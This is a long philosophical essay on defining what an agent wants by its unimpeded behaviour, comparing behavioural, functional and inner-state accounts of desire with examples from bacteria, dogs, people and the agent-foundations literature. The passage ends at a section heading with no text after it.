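# Defining what an agent wants by its unimpeded behaviour

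## The definition and its parts

The unimpeded-behaviour definition identifies a system's wants with what the system puts out and takes in when nothing interferes. Suppose a dog would eat the meat on the table if its owner let go of its collar. On this definition, the dog wants the meat even while the owner holds on.

Philosophers of mind have long argued over what desire is, mostly in humans. Researchers in agent foundations, who look for a general and preferably mathematical account of what an agent is, need a notion of wanting that also covers things without a human psychology. The unimpeded-behaviour definition is about the simplest answer anyone could give to either group.

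In notation, let s be the internal state of the system and e the circumstances around it. A function f takes the two together and returns what happens at the system's edge:

f(s, e) = (o, a)

Here o is the list of outputs that the system produces and a is the list of inputs that it absorbs. One of the possible circumstances, e₀, is the baseline, in which nothing interferes. The wants of a system in state s are then

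W(s) = f(s, e₀)

The second formula does not include the system's actual circumstances. They may suppress every output and block every intake, but W(s) stays the same as long as s does. If s changes, as it does when a dog eats, the wants can change too. W(s) concerns what would happen in e₀, so it can hold of a system that is never in e₀, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Which circumstances count as e₀ is disputed, but the everyday sense of "unimpeded" (no locks, leashes or wedges) is enough for a first look.

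### System, boundary, input and output

A system here is any part of the world that someone has marked off to study. The boundary separates the system from the rest of the world, and all inputs and outputs cross it. Cell membranes, garden fences and national borders are all boundaries.

*Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, defines "input" and "output" very broadly. An output is any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object in any manner. The unimpeded-behaviour definition can keep this meaning of "output", which includes movements, signals, heat and waste, but it needs a narrower meaning of "input". If someone holds out a loaf and a stone to a hungry man, light from both reaches his eyes, so both are sources of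 input in the 1943 sense, but he eats only the loaf. An absorbed input is something that the surroundings offer at the system's boundary and that the system takes in, when it could have ignored it, blocked it or expelled it.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch divided a living system's boundary into an active part, which the inside mainly controls, and a passive part, which the environment mainly controls. An observer can interpret the active part as the system's actions and the passive part as its perceptions. Critch noted that the parts could also be called "output" and "input", and that they need not occupy separate regions of space.

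Outputs fit fairly easily on the active side. Absorbed inputs are harder to place because they depend on both the surroundings and the agent. The surroundings determine how much sugar is at a bacterium's membrane, while the cell largely determines whether its membrane proteins carry that sugar inside. The cell could also detect the sugar, which would be a perception in Critch's sense, without absorbing it, so the second half of the definition cannot simply use his passive boundary.

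No living system can be completely sealed off. Antikythera's *Survival* explains that an organism needs a boundary to keep its integrity in a messy world, but it also has to take in energy to compute and matter to build itself, and it has to get rid of heat because it uses neither with perfect efficiency. Anything that stays alive therefore has entries under both o and a.

Someone still has to choose where to put the boundary before f has any values. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a commentary on the 1943 paper, illustrates this with a plant, which looks passive if we think of its energy as coming from the sun, outside it, and active if we think of it as spending energy it has already stored. The same choice arises for a person carrying a phone. If the phone is part of the system, every message it transmits is one of her outputs; otherwise, her outputs stop at the movement of her thumbs.

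### Three examples

Take a single bacterium, an *E. coli* cell, in a drop of water with some sugar dissolved in it, and put the boundary at its outer membrane. With nothing in the way, the cell swims towards the denser sugar, takes sugar in, and releases heat and waste. So the list o contains the swimming, the heat and the waste, while the list a contains the sugar. On the definition, the bacterium wants sugar, and it also wants to swim that way and to excrete. Now move the cell to a drop of plain water. It absorbs no sugar there, since there is none, but W(s) still includes sugar, because the baseline is a drop that has some. (The baseline has to offer the sugar. Otherwise the list of intakes would come out empty for the dull reason that there was nothing to take.)

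The conclusion about sugar agrees with ordinary speech. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) observed that everybody says a bacterium is going to get food, although it is "just" a physical system. He then asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf. The unimpeded-behaviour definition can be applied without answering this question, because it requires only the two lists.

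Next, a ball rests on a slope with a wedge under it. Its boundary is its surface, and its internal state is its mass, shape and material. The ball presses against the wedge and stays still, but it rolls down if the wedge is removed. If e₀ is the slope without the wedge, then W(s) consists of rolling downhill, with hardly anything under intakes, and the definition implies that the ball wants to roll down the slope even while the wedge holds it. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the AI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a physicist who might casually say that a rolling rock "wants" to be closer to the centre of the Earth. However, it reserves the term "wantlike" for things that steer around obstacles, which the definition as stated does not require.

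The last example is a woman in a locked room. Her boundary is her skin, e includes the lock, and e₀ is the same room with the door open. Whether she is rattling the handle and shouting or has given up and is reading, she wants to leave if she would walk out once the door was open. If she would stay in her chair and keep reading, she wants to stay. Two people could therefore both sit reading in that room and want different things, so the definition differs from the cruder idea that a system wants whatever it is in fact doing.

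### Behavioural, functional and inner-state accounts

Philosophers agree on most of what usually accompanies a desire but disagree about which of these features is essential. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) lists three main answers from those who treat desire as a natural phenomenon: it leads to action, it is closely connected with pleasure, or it lets the creature learn from reward. The unimpeded-behaviour definition is easier to place if we sort theories instead by where an investigator should look to find out what an agent wants.

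A behavioural account considers only what a system does or would do. The unimpeded-behaviour definition is one such account, related to the theory that a disposition to act is the only essential feature of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held. The s in the formula stands for an internal state, but it only records which condition the system is in. The definition doesn't restrict what s contains or how it works, so two systems with nothing in common inside have the same wants if their lists match at e₀. The behaviouristic method of Rosenblueth and his co-authors also deliberately leaves out the specific structure of the object.

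A functional account identifies a state inside the system by what it does. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, described one on which desire is whatever works together with belief to generate action, with no particular feeling required. On this account, the woman wants to leave because she is in a state that, combined with the belief that the door is open, would send her through it. If she believed the door was a painted fake, the same state would send her to the window.

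An inner-state account defines wanting by what it is made of, such as a feeling or a certain physical arrangement. *Machine wanting* (2013) holds that wants are physical things or events and that all goal-directed systems share a nested structure. It concludes that no machine built purely out of logic will ever want anything. Under the unimpeded-behaviour definition, by contrast, a theorem prover wants to print proofs because it prints them when run without interruption, whatever its internal structure.

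A clockwork duck shows how the three kinds of account differ. Suppose it is built to swallow grain and drop pellets, just as the live duck next to it does. On the unimpeded-behaviour definition, both ducks want grain. On a functional account, the clockwork duck wants grain only if it has a state that would combine with a belief about where the grain is, and it has no such belief. It also does not want grain on an account that requires a feeling of hunger.

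Some theories fall outside this sorting. In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, Hunter argues that wanting is lacking something one needs, and that a thing's needs derive from what it is to be a good thing of its kind. A want of this sort is neither a disposition to act nor a cause of action. Hunter's view and the unimpeded-behaviour definition can both imply that a bacterium in plain water wants sugar. But on Hunter's view, the bacterium wants sugar because it needs sugar and has none, regardless of what it would do with sugar in some other drop.

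### What the definition offers

The main attraction of a definition in terms of inputs and outputs is that it applies without adjustment to very different kinds of agent. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, counts worms, dogs, thermostats, aeroplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries as agents. An online edition, artint.info's *Agents*, adds the wind, gravity and a lamp. The range is similar in agent foundations. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview about understanding agency, discusses *E. coli* and financial markets as two cases of one subject. All of these can be described by what they take in and put out. For example, a firm takes in labour and materials and puts out goods, invoices and smoke, while a program takes in some of the data available to it and puts out text or commands.

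The textbook is more cautious. It distinguishes purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, from other agents, but treats this distinction as a modelling assumption. Modelling a dog as purposive makes sense for some applications but not for others. The unimpeded-behaviour definition leaves the modeller less freedom. Once someone has fixed the boundary and the baseline, it is a matter of fact that the dog and the lamp each have certain wants.

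The definition also requires no psychology in advance. Pettit's functional account needs beliefs before it can identify desires, and inner-state accounts have to locate the want somewhere inside the agent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) as tsvibt, showed how hard that can be in a discussion beneath his *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023). He reaches out and picks some blueberries, which in some way expresses his values, and asks where those values are. The circuits that control his hands are shaped by the hands he has. His visual cortex has learned to recognize blueberries. Deeper circuits coordinate these, but they rely on the others even to refer to blueberries, so it is not clear that he can exclude any of them. Nobody has to settle this on a behavioural account, because the want is defined by his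 picking and eating the berries when nothing is in the way.

In principle, anyone can check the result by putting the system into e₀ and recording what crosses the boundary. This takes a few seconds for the ball, and requires a microscope and a clean drop of sugar water for the bacterium. It is close to impossible for a firm, since nobody can suspend the law and the competition to see what the firm would do, so the evidence has to come from partial relaxations, such as the repeal of one regulation. Even the easy checks assume that moving the system into e₀ doesn't change s.

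### Why not do without the word

Someone could accept all of this and still object that W is unnecessary. The function f already gives the system's behaviour in every circumstance, so there may be no reason to single out its value at e₀ and call it "wants". It might be cleaner to keep f and drop the talk of wanting.

In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), Benson-Tilsen considered dropping the concept of wanting, and he conceded that this is sometimes the right way to treat a confused idea. He thought designers of AI lose nothing by giving up the concept of anger, for example. Wanting is different because a system that plans predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses among the actions by those results. Something has to determine which results it steers towards, and a person who stops using the words "want" and "goal" still has to explain what that something is. Benson-Tilsen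 expected people who dropped the concept to reintroduce it piece by piece, and he compared this to a programmers' joke that any sufficiently complicated C program contains a slow, buggy version of half of Lisp.

His argument is about AI, but it also applies to anything that plans, including the woman in the locked room if she is working out how to escape, and it seems right for those cases. It does not apply to the ball, which compares no outcomes, and it probably does not apply to the bacterium. The argument for saying that those two want things is only that having one concept for everything is convenient, which is a weaker reason.

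The argument also does not show that W(s) is the concept that planning requires. According to *Human wanting* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023), people who say that a human deeply wants something expect her to use new knowledge to pursue it, to look for ways of becoming able to get it if she cannot get it now, to interpret it sensibly where it is ambiguous, and to go on wanting it as she learns and changes. An observer who concludes from another kind of mind's behaviour that it "wants" something may expect all of this of it too. Those expectations may be false, because they come from experience with humans and the behaviour alone does not support them.

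In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, Benson-Tilsen's central question is what determines the effects of a mind. He looks for something like a rudder, an element that fixes where the mind ends up taking the world, and for whatever else the mind must contain for that element to function. W(s) instead lists the effects and intakes that would occur at the baseline, and does not specify what inside the system produces them.

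## Wants as outputs

The idea that a want is a pending output is much older than agent foundations. Thomas Hobbes and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both described desire as a kind of push, and Leibniz added that it leads to action unless something stops it.

### Endeavour and force

In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that every visible movement of the body begins with a smaller one inside it. Anything that crosses a large space must first cross a small part of it, so before a man walks or speaks, motions too slight to see must occur inside him. Hobbes called these small motions "endeavour". He defined appetite, or desire, as endeavour towards the thing that causes it, and aversion as endeavour away from something. He meant literal motion. The university philosophers of his time held that a mere appetite to move contains only "metaphorical" motion, and Hobbes replied that bodies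 and motions, unlike words, cannot be metaphorical.

It was Leibniz, not that chapter, who said that an endeavour becomes action unless something hinders it. He did so in a short article of 1694 on the reform of metaphysics, and Myrdal (2024) quotes the passage in *Leibniz and the Metaphysics of Powers*. Leibniz argues that a "faculty", as the scholastic philosophers understood it, is only a possibility of acting and needs a stimulus from outside, whereas active force already contains an effort and so "needs no help but only the removal of an impediment". The ball behind its wedge is a fair illustration, since nobody has to push it once the wedge is gone.

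Leibniz applied the same thought to the will in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue with John Locke's views (put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2005). He wrote that volition is the effort to move towards what one finds good and away from what one finds bad. Will and power together produce action, because any endeavour results in action unless something prevents it. But he did not think that everything that moves unimpeded has a will. He remarked that if acting without impediment made a thing free, a ball set going along a smooth path would be a free agent. He kept the word "volition" for efforts that a mind can be aware of, and called those that arise from unnoticed perceptions "appetitions".

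The same dialogue contains a case similar to that of the woman in the locked room. The speaker who represents Locke imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person the man has been anxious to see, then locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted, and stays voluntarily, although he could not leave if he tried. Under the unimpeded-behaviour definition, he wants to stay, because he would also stay if the door were open.

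It is less clear what a want does while something blocks it. Julia Jorati takes Leibniz's forces to be dispositions that show themselves whenever nothing prevents them, which is very close to W(s). Myrdal disagrees, arguing that for Leibniz force always produces some action. An impeded force doesn't reach its full effect, but it is at work the whole time, so he thinks we should call it an activity and not a disposition. Hobbes's endeavours are also real motions going on now.

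If wants were like that, the woman who has given up on the door and picked up a book could want to leave only if something in her were still pushing her to go. W(s) requires only that she would go if the door opened. This seems the better view of wanting, because people plainly have wants that are inactive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who may want a new pair of skates for two or three months, though the desire is at the back of his mind for most of that time. But if the woman's desire to leave is inactive, an observer has nothing to measure until the door opens.

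### The dispositional theory

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." Defining wanting as trying to get would be too narrow, because people can want things they aren't trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has run out and can't face going to the shop. She isn't trying to get one, but she would if it were more convenient. This suggests a simple theory, on which an organism desires P if it is disposed to act so as to bring about P.

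Robert Stalnaker gave a more careful version in *Inquiry* (1984). On his theory, to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true. To set this beside W(s), let B(s) be the set of possible worlds in which everything that the system believes is true, and let g(o, w) be what comes about when the system produces outputs o in world w. Then, roughly,

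the system wants P if g(o, w) tends to include P for the worlds w in B(s)

where o is what the system has a disposition to do.

Stalnaker's theory differs from W(s) in two ways. The first is in what a want is for. W(s) is a list of outputs and intakes, whereas Stalnaker's P is an outcome. When Nora, another of the encyclopedia's characters, desires tea, her outputs include walking to the kitchen and filling a kettle, and W(s) lists these with everything else she does. On Stalnaker's theory, the want is for what these movements would achieve, for instance that Nora drinks a cup of tea soon, rather than that she owns one and never drinks it.

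The second difference is that W(s) lists what the system would do if nothing interfered, while in Stalnaker's theory we take what the system is disposed to do and imagine that it is right about the world.

A stock example from moral philosophy shows why the definition has to take beliefs into account. A man wants a gin and tonic. The bottle in front of him contains petrol, but he believes it is gin, so he pours some into a glass, adds tonic and drinks it. Nothing impedes him, so his actual outputs are his unimpeded outputs. W(s) therefore implies that he wants to drink petrol, which is false. Stalnaker's theory gives the right result because the worlds that count are those where his beliefs are true, and in those worlds the same movements end with him drinking gin.

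Even if we count the man's mistake as a kind of interference, the purely behavioural definition still relies on belief, because we need to know what he thinks is in the bottle to choose the baseline e₀. A room in which the bottle really does contain gin works for this man because he took it for gin. A second man who took the same bottle for water would need a baseline with water in it.

Michael Smith (1987) defended a theory of this kind and tried to distinguish desire from belief in the same dispositional terms. Philosophers since Anscombe have said that the two have opposite directions of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which the world makes true, and desires to commands, which someone fulfils by changing the world. Smith proposed that a belief that P tends to disappear when the person perceives that P is false, while a desire that P tends to persist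 and to dispose the person to bring P about. When the man tastes the petrol, he stops believing that the glass contains gin, but he still wants gin and starts looking for another bottle.

Believing that a thing cannot be had can also end or weaken the desire for it, as the speaker for Locke observes in Leibniz's dialogue. This does not refute Smith, whose contrast concerns learning that one has no gin, not learning that there is no gin to be had. But it does mean that a desire's persistence depends on what else the person believes. Philosophers disagree about what direction of fit is. Some explain it by what ought to conform to what, and others by what tends to cause what.

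As the encyclopedia states it, Smith's version of the theory is that to desire P is to be disposed to take *whatever* actions one believes are likely to bring about P. The word "whatever" makes this importantly different from Stalnaker's version, though the two sound alike.

### Outputs that nobody wants

A sleeping dog gives off heat when nothing impedes it, so the definition implies that it wants to give off heat. The obvious reply is that giving off heat isn't something the dog does in the relevant sense. Hobbes distinguished "vital" from "voluntary" motions. Vital motions, such as the pulse, breathing, digestion and excretion, continue without any help from the imagination. Voluntary motions, such as walking and speaking, depend on a prior thought of where to go, which way and what to do. If only voluntary motions express wants, the dog's heat and heartbeat don't count as things it wants.

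This reply is reasonable for dogs and people, but it does not sort outputs by what they are physically. Hobbes put excretion among the vital motions, then listed an appetite for excretion among those that people are born with. So we can't just remove certain kinds of item from the list o. We have to know how each output came about, and o does not record that. The reply also doesn't help with the bacterium, which presumably imagines nothing, so its swimming would be removed from the list along with its heat.

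Tics and reflexes are movements of the limbs or face, so they look more like actions than heat does. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a woman who tends to stutter. On the simple theory she desires to stutter, since she is disposed to do it. The version with beliefs avoids this conclusion. If she wanted to stutter, she would also tend to do other things she thought would make her stutter, such as choosing the words that give her most trouble, and she doesn't. The dispositional theorist's reply works here, and it also distinguishes between sneezes that could look identical. Someone about to sneeze in a concert hall has no tendency to do anything else that would make him sneeze, so on this version he doesn't want to. But a man whose sneeze won't come, and who turns to a bright lamp because he believes it will help, does want to sneeze.

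Foreseen side effects are harder to exclude. Suppose the gin drinker knows he will leave a dirty glass behind. In every world where his beliefs are true, his movements produce a dirty glass as well as a drink of gin. Read literally, Stalnaker's formula implies that he desires both. Adding his beliefs excludes outcomes he did not foresee, such as the petrol, but not those he did.

The word "whatever" helps here. If the man wanted a dirty glass, he would be disposed to do whatever he believed would produce one. Suppose he came to believe that the only clean glass was broken and that he would have to drink from the bottle. He would drink from the bottle, and would not borrow a glass from the neighbours just to dirty it. His behaviour follows his beliefs about how to get gin, not his beliefs about how to get dirty glasses. So the theorist can answer the objection, but only by looking at what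 the man would do if he had different beliefs.

A tennis player described by the philosopher Dennis Stampe (1986) is a harder case for the theory. He believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way and double faults. He is disposed to do something that he believes will bring about a double fault, though he very much wants not to double fault. Changing his belief may not help, because if he became convinced that some other serve would cause a double fault, his nerves might make him serve that way instead.

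The theorist can still reply that the player knows he could double fault more easily by tapping both balls into the net, yet has no tendency to do so. His disposition covers only the few movements that nerves can cause, whereas a desire should cover every means that he believes would work and can carry out. This seems to answer Stampe, but the theory then depends on a vague judgement about how many means are enough.

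Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987), changes the theory so that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions, whether or not it actually disposes the agent to act. The player's belief about his serve does cause double faults, but that is not its function, so this version handles Stampe's case. However, a state's biological function depends on facts that f leaves out, so anyone who adopts this version gives up on defining wants by unimpeded behaviour. Two systems could respond alike in every possible circumstance and still differ in the functions of their inner states, if natural selection shaped one and the other came together by accident.

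Warren Quinn (1993) described a man who is disposed to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't do this to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. None of the replies so far addresses this case, because the man's behaviour closely follows his beliefs. If he thinks the switch is at the back, he reaches round the back, and we can suppose that if he finds the radio unplugged, he looks for a socket. The dispositional theory therefore implies that he wants the radios on, but many readers feel that he doesn't.

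The best reply is to accept that the man does want the radios on, and that this is a strange want because he has no reason for it and gets nothing out of it. Quinn was mainly concerned with whether a bare disposition could make an action reasonable. He may well be right that it can't, but a theory of wanting does not have to make every want reasonable. This reply is adequate for a definition that also has to cover bacteria and firms, but less satisfying for anyone who hoped that a person's desires would make her actions intelligible to others.

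Such a critic might require that the agent see something good in what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers rats as a possible counterexample. They seem to want to get away from cats and be near other rats, but they do not seem to represent anything as good. If rats can want things without a notion of goodness, it is hard to see why people couldn't.

A more ordinary kind of output also seems to lack a want. A man goes to a parents' meeting at his child's school because he judges that he ought to, though he would much rather stay at home. Philosophers such as John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that a judgement of this sort can move someone to act without any prior desire. If so, the dispositional theory counts two different states as desires because they have the same effects. Its defenders can deny that a belief alone ever moves anyone. Some draw on David Lewis, who showed that the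 idea that a rational person is motivated to bring about P to the extent that she believes P is good leads to inconsistencies within a familiar form of decision theory. Other philosophers have answered Lewis by reformulating the idea, so his result has not settled the question.

Under the unimpeded-behaviour definition, the simplest option is to say that the man wants to attend, in a broad sense of "want" that includes wanting to do one's duty. That is an acceptable use of the word, but the definition then can't express the everyday contrast between what he wants to do and what he thinks he should do, because both produce the same behaviour at the boundary, walking to the school.

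### Wants that produce no outputs

Unimpeded outputs can also miss wants, most often because the agent acts on a different want. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants to stay in bed but gets up and makes breakfast because he also wants to get some things done. With nothing in his way, his output is making breakfast. A list of his wants based on his outputs would therefore leave out staying in bed, although he thinks longingly of bed as he cooks. Hobbes described the same pattern in deliberation, where appetites and aversions alternate until the last one leads directly to action. He called that last appetite the will, and said that an earlier one that came to nothing was only an inclination.

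The dispositional theorist can say that each want disposes a person to act *other things being equal*, and that here they are not equal. The man would have stayed in bed if he had had nothing to do. This reply seems right, and it accounts for the desire he didn't act on. But W(s) has no "other things being equal" clause. To get the same result, we would have to count rival wants as interference, and each want would then need its own baseline in which all its rivals are absent.

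Moods raise a related problem. A father's disposition to act for his child's good may be weaker when he is sleepy or miserable than when he is cheerful, although he does not seem to want the child's good any less. The theorist can reply that tiredness blocks the disposition without removing it, as the owner's grip on the collar blocks the dog. This reply is plausible for one bad night but less so if the father is tired for ten years, because at some point it is more natural to say that his dispositions have changed.

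Some desires cannot be fulfilled by any action, so they seem to involve no disposition to act. The encyclopedia lists a desire never to have been born, a desire that pi be a rational number, and a desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Hobbes had already noted that people do not deliberate about the past, because they obviously cannot change it.

One reply is that these are wishes and not desires. In Leibniz's dialogue, the speaker for Locke uses "velleity" for the lowest degree of desire, a faint wish that a person does nothing to fulfil. But wishes about the past need not be faint. A driver who has run over a dog may wish he had taken another road more intensely than he has ever wanted gin. If we don't count his attitude as wanting, the reason is that it has no outputs, not that it is weak.

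David Wall (2009) held instead that the disposition exists even here, but that reasonable people are unlikely to act on it. In the driver's case, this could mean that he would press a button if he came to believe that doing so would undo the accident. He no doubt would, but this seems to be a consequence of his wish rather than what the wish consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports much the same objection. The example also depends on his holding a belief that he now regards as absurd, so removing obstacles would not lead him to press the button. It is therefore better to accept that W(s) excludes wishes about the past and to state that it covers only wants for things that the system could affect.

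Complete paralysis looks like the clearest case of wanting without output, but it covers two kinds of case. If the damage lies between the brain and the muscles, the unimpeded-behaviour definition works well. Locke's paralytic, whom Leibniz also discusses, prefers sitting still to walking away, so his sitting may be voluntary even though he couldn't do otherwise. A second paralysed man might long to get up. Neither of them moves, but if a surgeon restored the connection, the first would go on sitting and the second would walk off. The definition therefore correctly assigns them different wants, because the paralysis has blocked the second man's disposition to walk without removing it.

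The harder case is an injury that destroys the disposition itself, so that the patient can still feel enjoyment and sorrow but nothing in her is ready to produce an action. Repairing her would mean building a new disposition, not releasing an old one, so what she did afterwards would be evidence only about the repaired woman. The dispositional theorist can consistently insist that the patient no longer wants anything. But that is hard to believe of someone who is still aware of the world and would be delighted to hear that her daughter was safe, even though she would show no outward sign of it.

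In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, a species in this patient's situation. They are rooted to the spot and have never been able to act, but they think and feel, and they care a great deal about the weather. When they hope for sun and get it, they are pleased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Strawson thought such beings were conceivable and would desire the things that would please them. If that is right, a disposition to act can't be essential to desire.

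We can't define what the Weather Watchers want by what they would do if they had the means. Suppose we gave one of them a lever that controls the clouds. It has no limbs, so we would also have to give it an arm and some way for its hopes to move the arm. We could wire the arm so that hoping for sun made it pull the lever for sun, or so that the same hope made it pull the lever for rain. We would choose the first wiring because we already know what the creature wants. Nothing in its original state determines which wiring is correct, since it never had any connection between hoping and moving that something could block.

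The alternative is to say that Weather Watchers only wish and don't want anything. This is the same move as with the driver, and just as consistent, but harder to accept because it applies to a creature's whole emotional life. Someone developing a theory of agents may accept it on the ground that a Weather Watcher isn't an agent. Even so, W(s) is not empty for these creatures. If they have warm bodies, they give off heat, so under the definition they want to give off heat and do not want sunshine.

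On Strawson's own theory, to desire P is to be disposed to feel pleasure when P seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. The theory fits the Weather Watchers, but many philosophers think that getting what one wants causes pleasure, and a cause can't be the same thing as its effect. The theory also implies that a bacterium or a firm wants nothing, unless it can feel pleasure.

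### Which outputs count, and where belief goes

The replies that worked on tics and side effects have something in common. They look at how the outputs would change if the system's beliefs changed. We can write this into the definition by splitting the internal state s into two parts, so that s = (b, d), where b is what the system believes and d is everything else about it. Hold d fixed and try out a range of different beliefs. The system wants P if, for each b in the range,

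f((b, d), e₀) yields outputs that would bring about P if b were true

The range must include only beliefs according to which the system has some way to get P, since otherwise no system would ever pass.

This test gives the right results for the gin drinker. Whether he believes the gin is in the bottle, in the cupboard or at the bar across the road, he does something that would get him gin if he were right. The dirty glass fails the test because he does nothing to get one when he believes he must drink from the bottle. His body heat also fails, provided that the range of beliefs includes an odd one, such as that he will stay warm only if he presses a button, and that he would not press it. (He might press it if he were cold, but then he would want the heat.) Opening the bottle fails because he leaves it alone when he believes there is a full glass on the table. So the test picks out what he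 wants for its own sake, at least in this situation, and excludes what he wants only as a means.

Someone still has to choose the range of beliefs. If it contains only beliefs on which every drink leaves a dirty glass, the dirty glass passes the test. The test also assumes that b can change while d stays the same. But according to the encyclopedia, Smith (1994) held that coming to believe one would want something if one were rational tends to produce a new desire for it. A belief like that can't go into the range, because testing for the want might create it.

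The revised definition is also no longer purely behavioural. It must identify a part of s that represents the world and can be true or false, which brings it close to the functional account that Pettit described. People have such a part. The nearest thing in a bacterium is the state of its receptors, and it is doubtful that a receptor can be mistaken. Some chemicals attract *E. coli* although the cell cannot feed on them. We could say that the cell takes the chemical for food, as the man took petrol for gin, or that it wants to swim towards the chemical and is making no mistake. The ball on the slope has nothing that could serve as b, so we cannot try out different beliefs on it or separate its rolling from the small amount of heat it gives off on the way down.

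## Wants as absorbed inputs

A dog eating from a bowl takes in meat, but also air, dust and traces of washing-up liquid. Under the unimpeded-behaviour definition these are all absorbed inputs, so the list contains far more than anyone would say the dog wants. One way to shorten it is to look at how each input affects the dog's behaviour. The dog keeps eating as it takes in air and dust, but once it has had enough meat it stops and lies down.

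### Russell's behaviour-cycles

Bertrand Russell built a theory of desire in this way in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). A hungry animal is restless, goes where food is often found, sniffs about, eats and then perhaps goes to sleep. Most people infer a hungry state of mind from this behaviour and use it to predict what the animal will do next. Russell thought this inference unnecessary and used "hunger" to mean the observable pattern of behaviour itself.

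He called the pattern a behaviour-cycle. It is a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it when nothing interrupts it, normally bringing a period of quiet. The animal desires that purpose while the cycle is in progress.

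The proviso about interruption has much the same function as the baseline e₀. But in Russell's account, a purpose is a single result, not a list, and the animal need not absorb it. For instance, a dog may pace the hall until its owner comes home. A desire, in his account, also lasts only as long as the activity does, so the woman who has settled down to read in the locked room has no desire to leave.

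According to Russell, the activity starts in people with discomfort, which he defined as a sensation that prompts movements that tend to end it. Desire therefore pushes people away from their present state rather than pulling them towards an imagined one. Only experience can show what will end a discomfort, so people are often wrong about what they want.

Russell saw that his description also fits a river, which keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a place it could leave only by going uphill. He thought that we avoid saying rivers desire the sea because physics explains how water moves, and that we might stop attributing desires to animals too if we knew more about them. He also considered an animal that struggles as it falls over a cliff and lies still at the bottom. We aren't tempted to say that it wanted to hit the ground, partly because the fall is obviously mechanical and partly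 because an animal that survives such a fall tends not to repeat it. Unfortunately, his definitions leave out this point about repetition, which contains the beginning of a better theory.

### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein objects in section 22 of *Philosophical Remarks* that if I want an apple and someone punches me in the stomach so that I lose my appetite, then on this theory I wanted the punch. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell himself had used a similar argument in 1913, against William James's theory of knowledge. In Russell's example, he sets off to look for his dog in the next street and falls into a coal-cellar into which the dog has also fallen. He finds the dog, but he did not know where it was. Griffin changes the example so that the dog is not in the cellar, and uses it against Russell's later theory. The fall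 ends the search, so the theory seems to imply that Russell desired to fall into the cellar.

Russell's interruption clause covers the cellar quite well, but it's less clear that it covers the punch. By "accident" he meant the intervention of purely physical laws that cause mechanical movements, and a philosopher falls into a cellar as any heavy object would. The punch does double the man up, but he could straighten up and go on looking for an apple. He stops because he feels sick, and nausea is a bodily reaction, as feeling full is. We can also replace the punch with a smell from the drains that takes away his appetite, so that he sits down again. Nothing has moved him mechanically, he isn't dead, and sitting in a chair is hardly a new behaviour-cycle.

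We could stretch "accident" to include punches and smells, but the natural reason for doing so is that they stopped him before he got what he was after, and the theory was meant to tell us what he was after. Baumann makes this charge of circularity in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*. What counts as an accident depends on what the behaviour-cycle is, so Russell cannot use accidents to define behaviour-cycles. The behaviour also does not settle whether an animal has gone through one long cycle or an interrupted one followed by a complete one. The clause deals with deaths and falls, but it does not answer Wittgenstein.

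Griffin considers a statistical defence, on which the purpose of a cycle is the result that *tends* to end it. Searches for apples rarely end in punches, so a punch would not count as their purpose. But it is hard to choose which behaviour to count. Counting only searches for apples assumes the answer, while counting every walk to the kitchen followed by the opening of a cupboard includes people who want biscuits, corkscrews or mousetraps. The defence also has trouble with one of Russell's own examples, in which a boy is employed to frighten off a bird on its way to eat some peas. If the boy nearly always succeeds, nearly all the bird's approaches end in fright, and the statistical definition implies that the bird wants to be frightened.

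Baumann distinguishes three things that Russell's theory does not. A desire can cease for any reason. It is satisfied when the creature's own behaviour brings the creature pleasure or relief, and fulfilled when the thing desired comes about. Annie may eat the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or find that a cheese sandwich pleases her more. The punch only makes the desire cease, and Baumann thinks Russell could exclude it by requiring pleasure at the end of the cycle. But he sees no way for Russell to explain fulfilment in terms of satisfaction, because Annie's desire was for ham even if cheese would have made her happier.

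In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2020) also argues that there are several concepts of satisfaction, and applies them to desires that Derek Parfit described as implicitly conditional on their own persistence. The wish for an apple is plausibly one of these. If the apple arrives after the punch, the man gets what he wished for but no longer has any use for it.

How much this matters depends on the agent. Annie can say she wants ham and mean ham specifically. With a dog, there may be no fact about whether it wanted this particular meat or anything that would fill it. In that case, an account of satisfaction may be all anyone needs.

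### Whyte on what we do again

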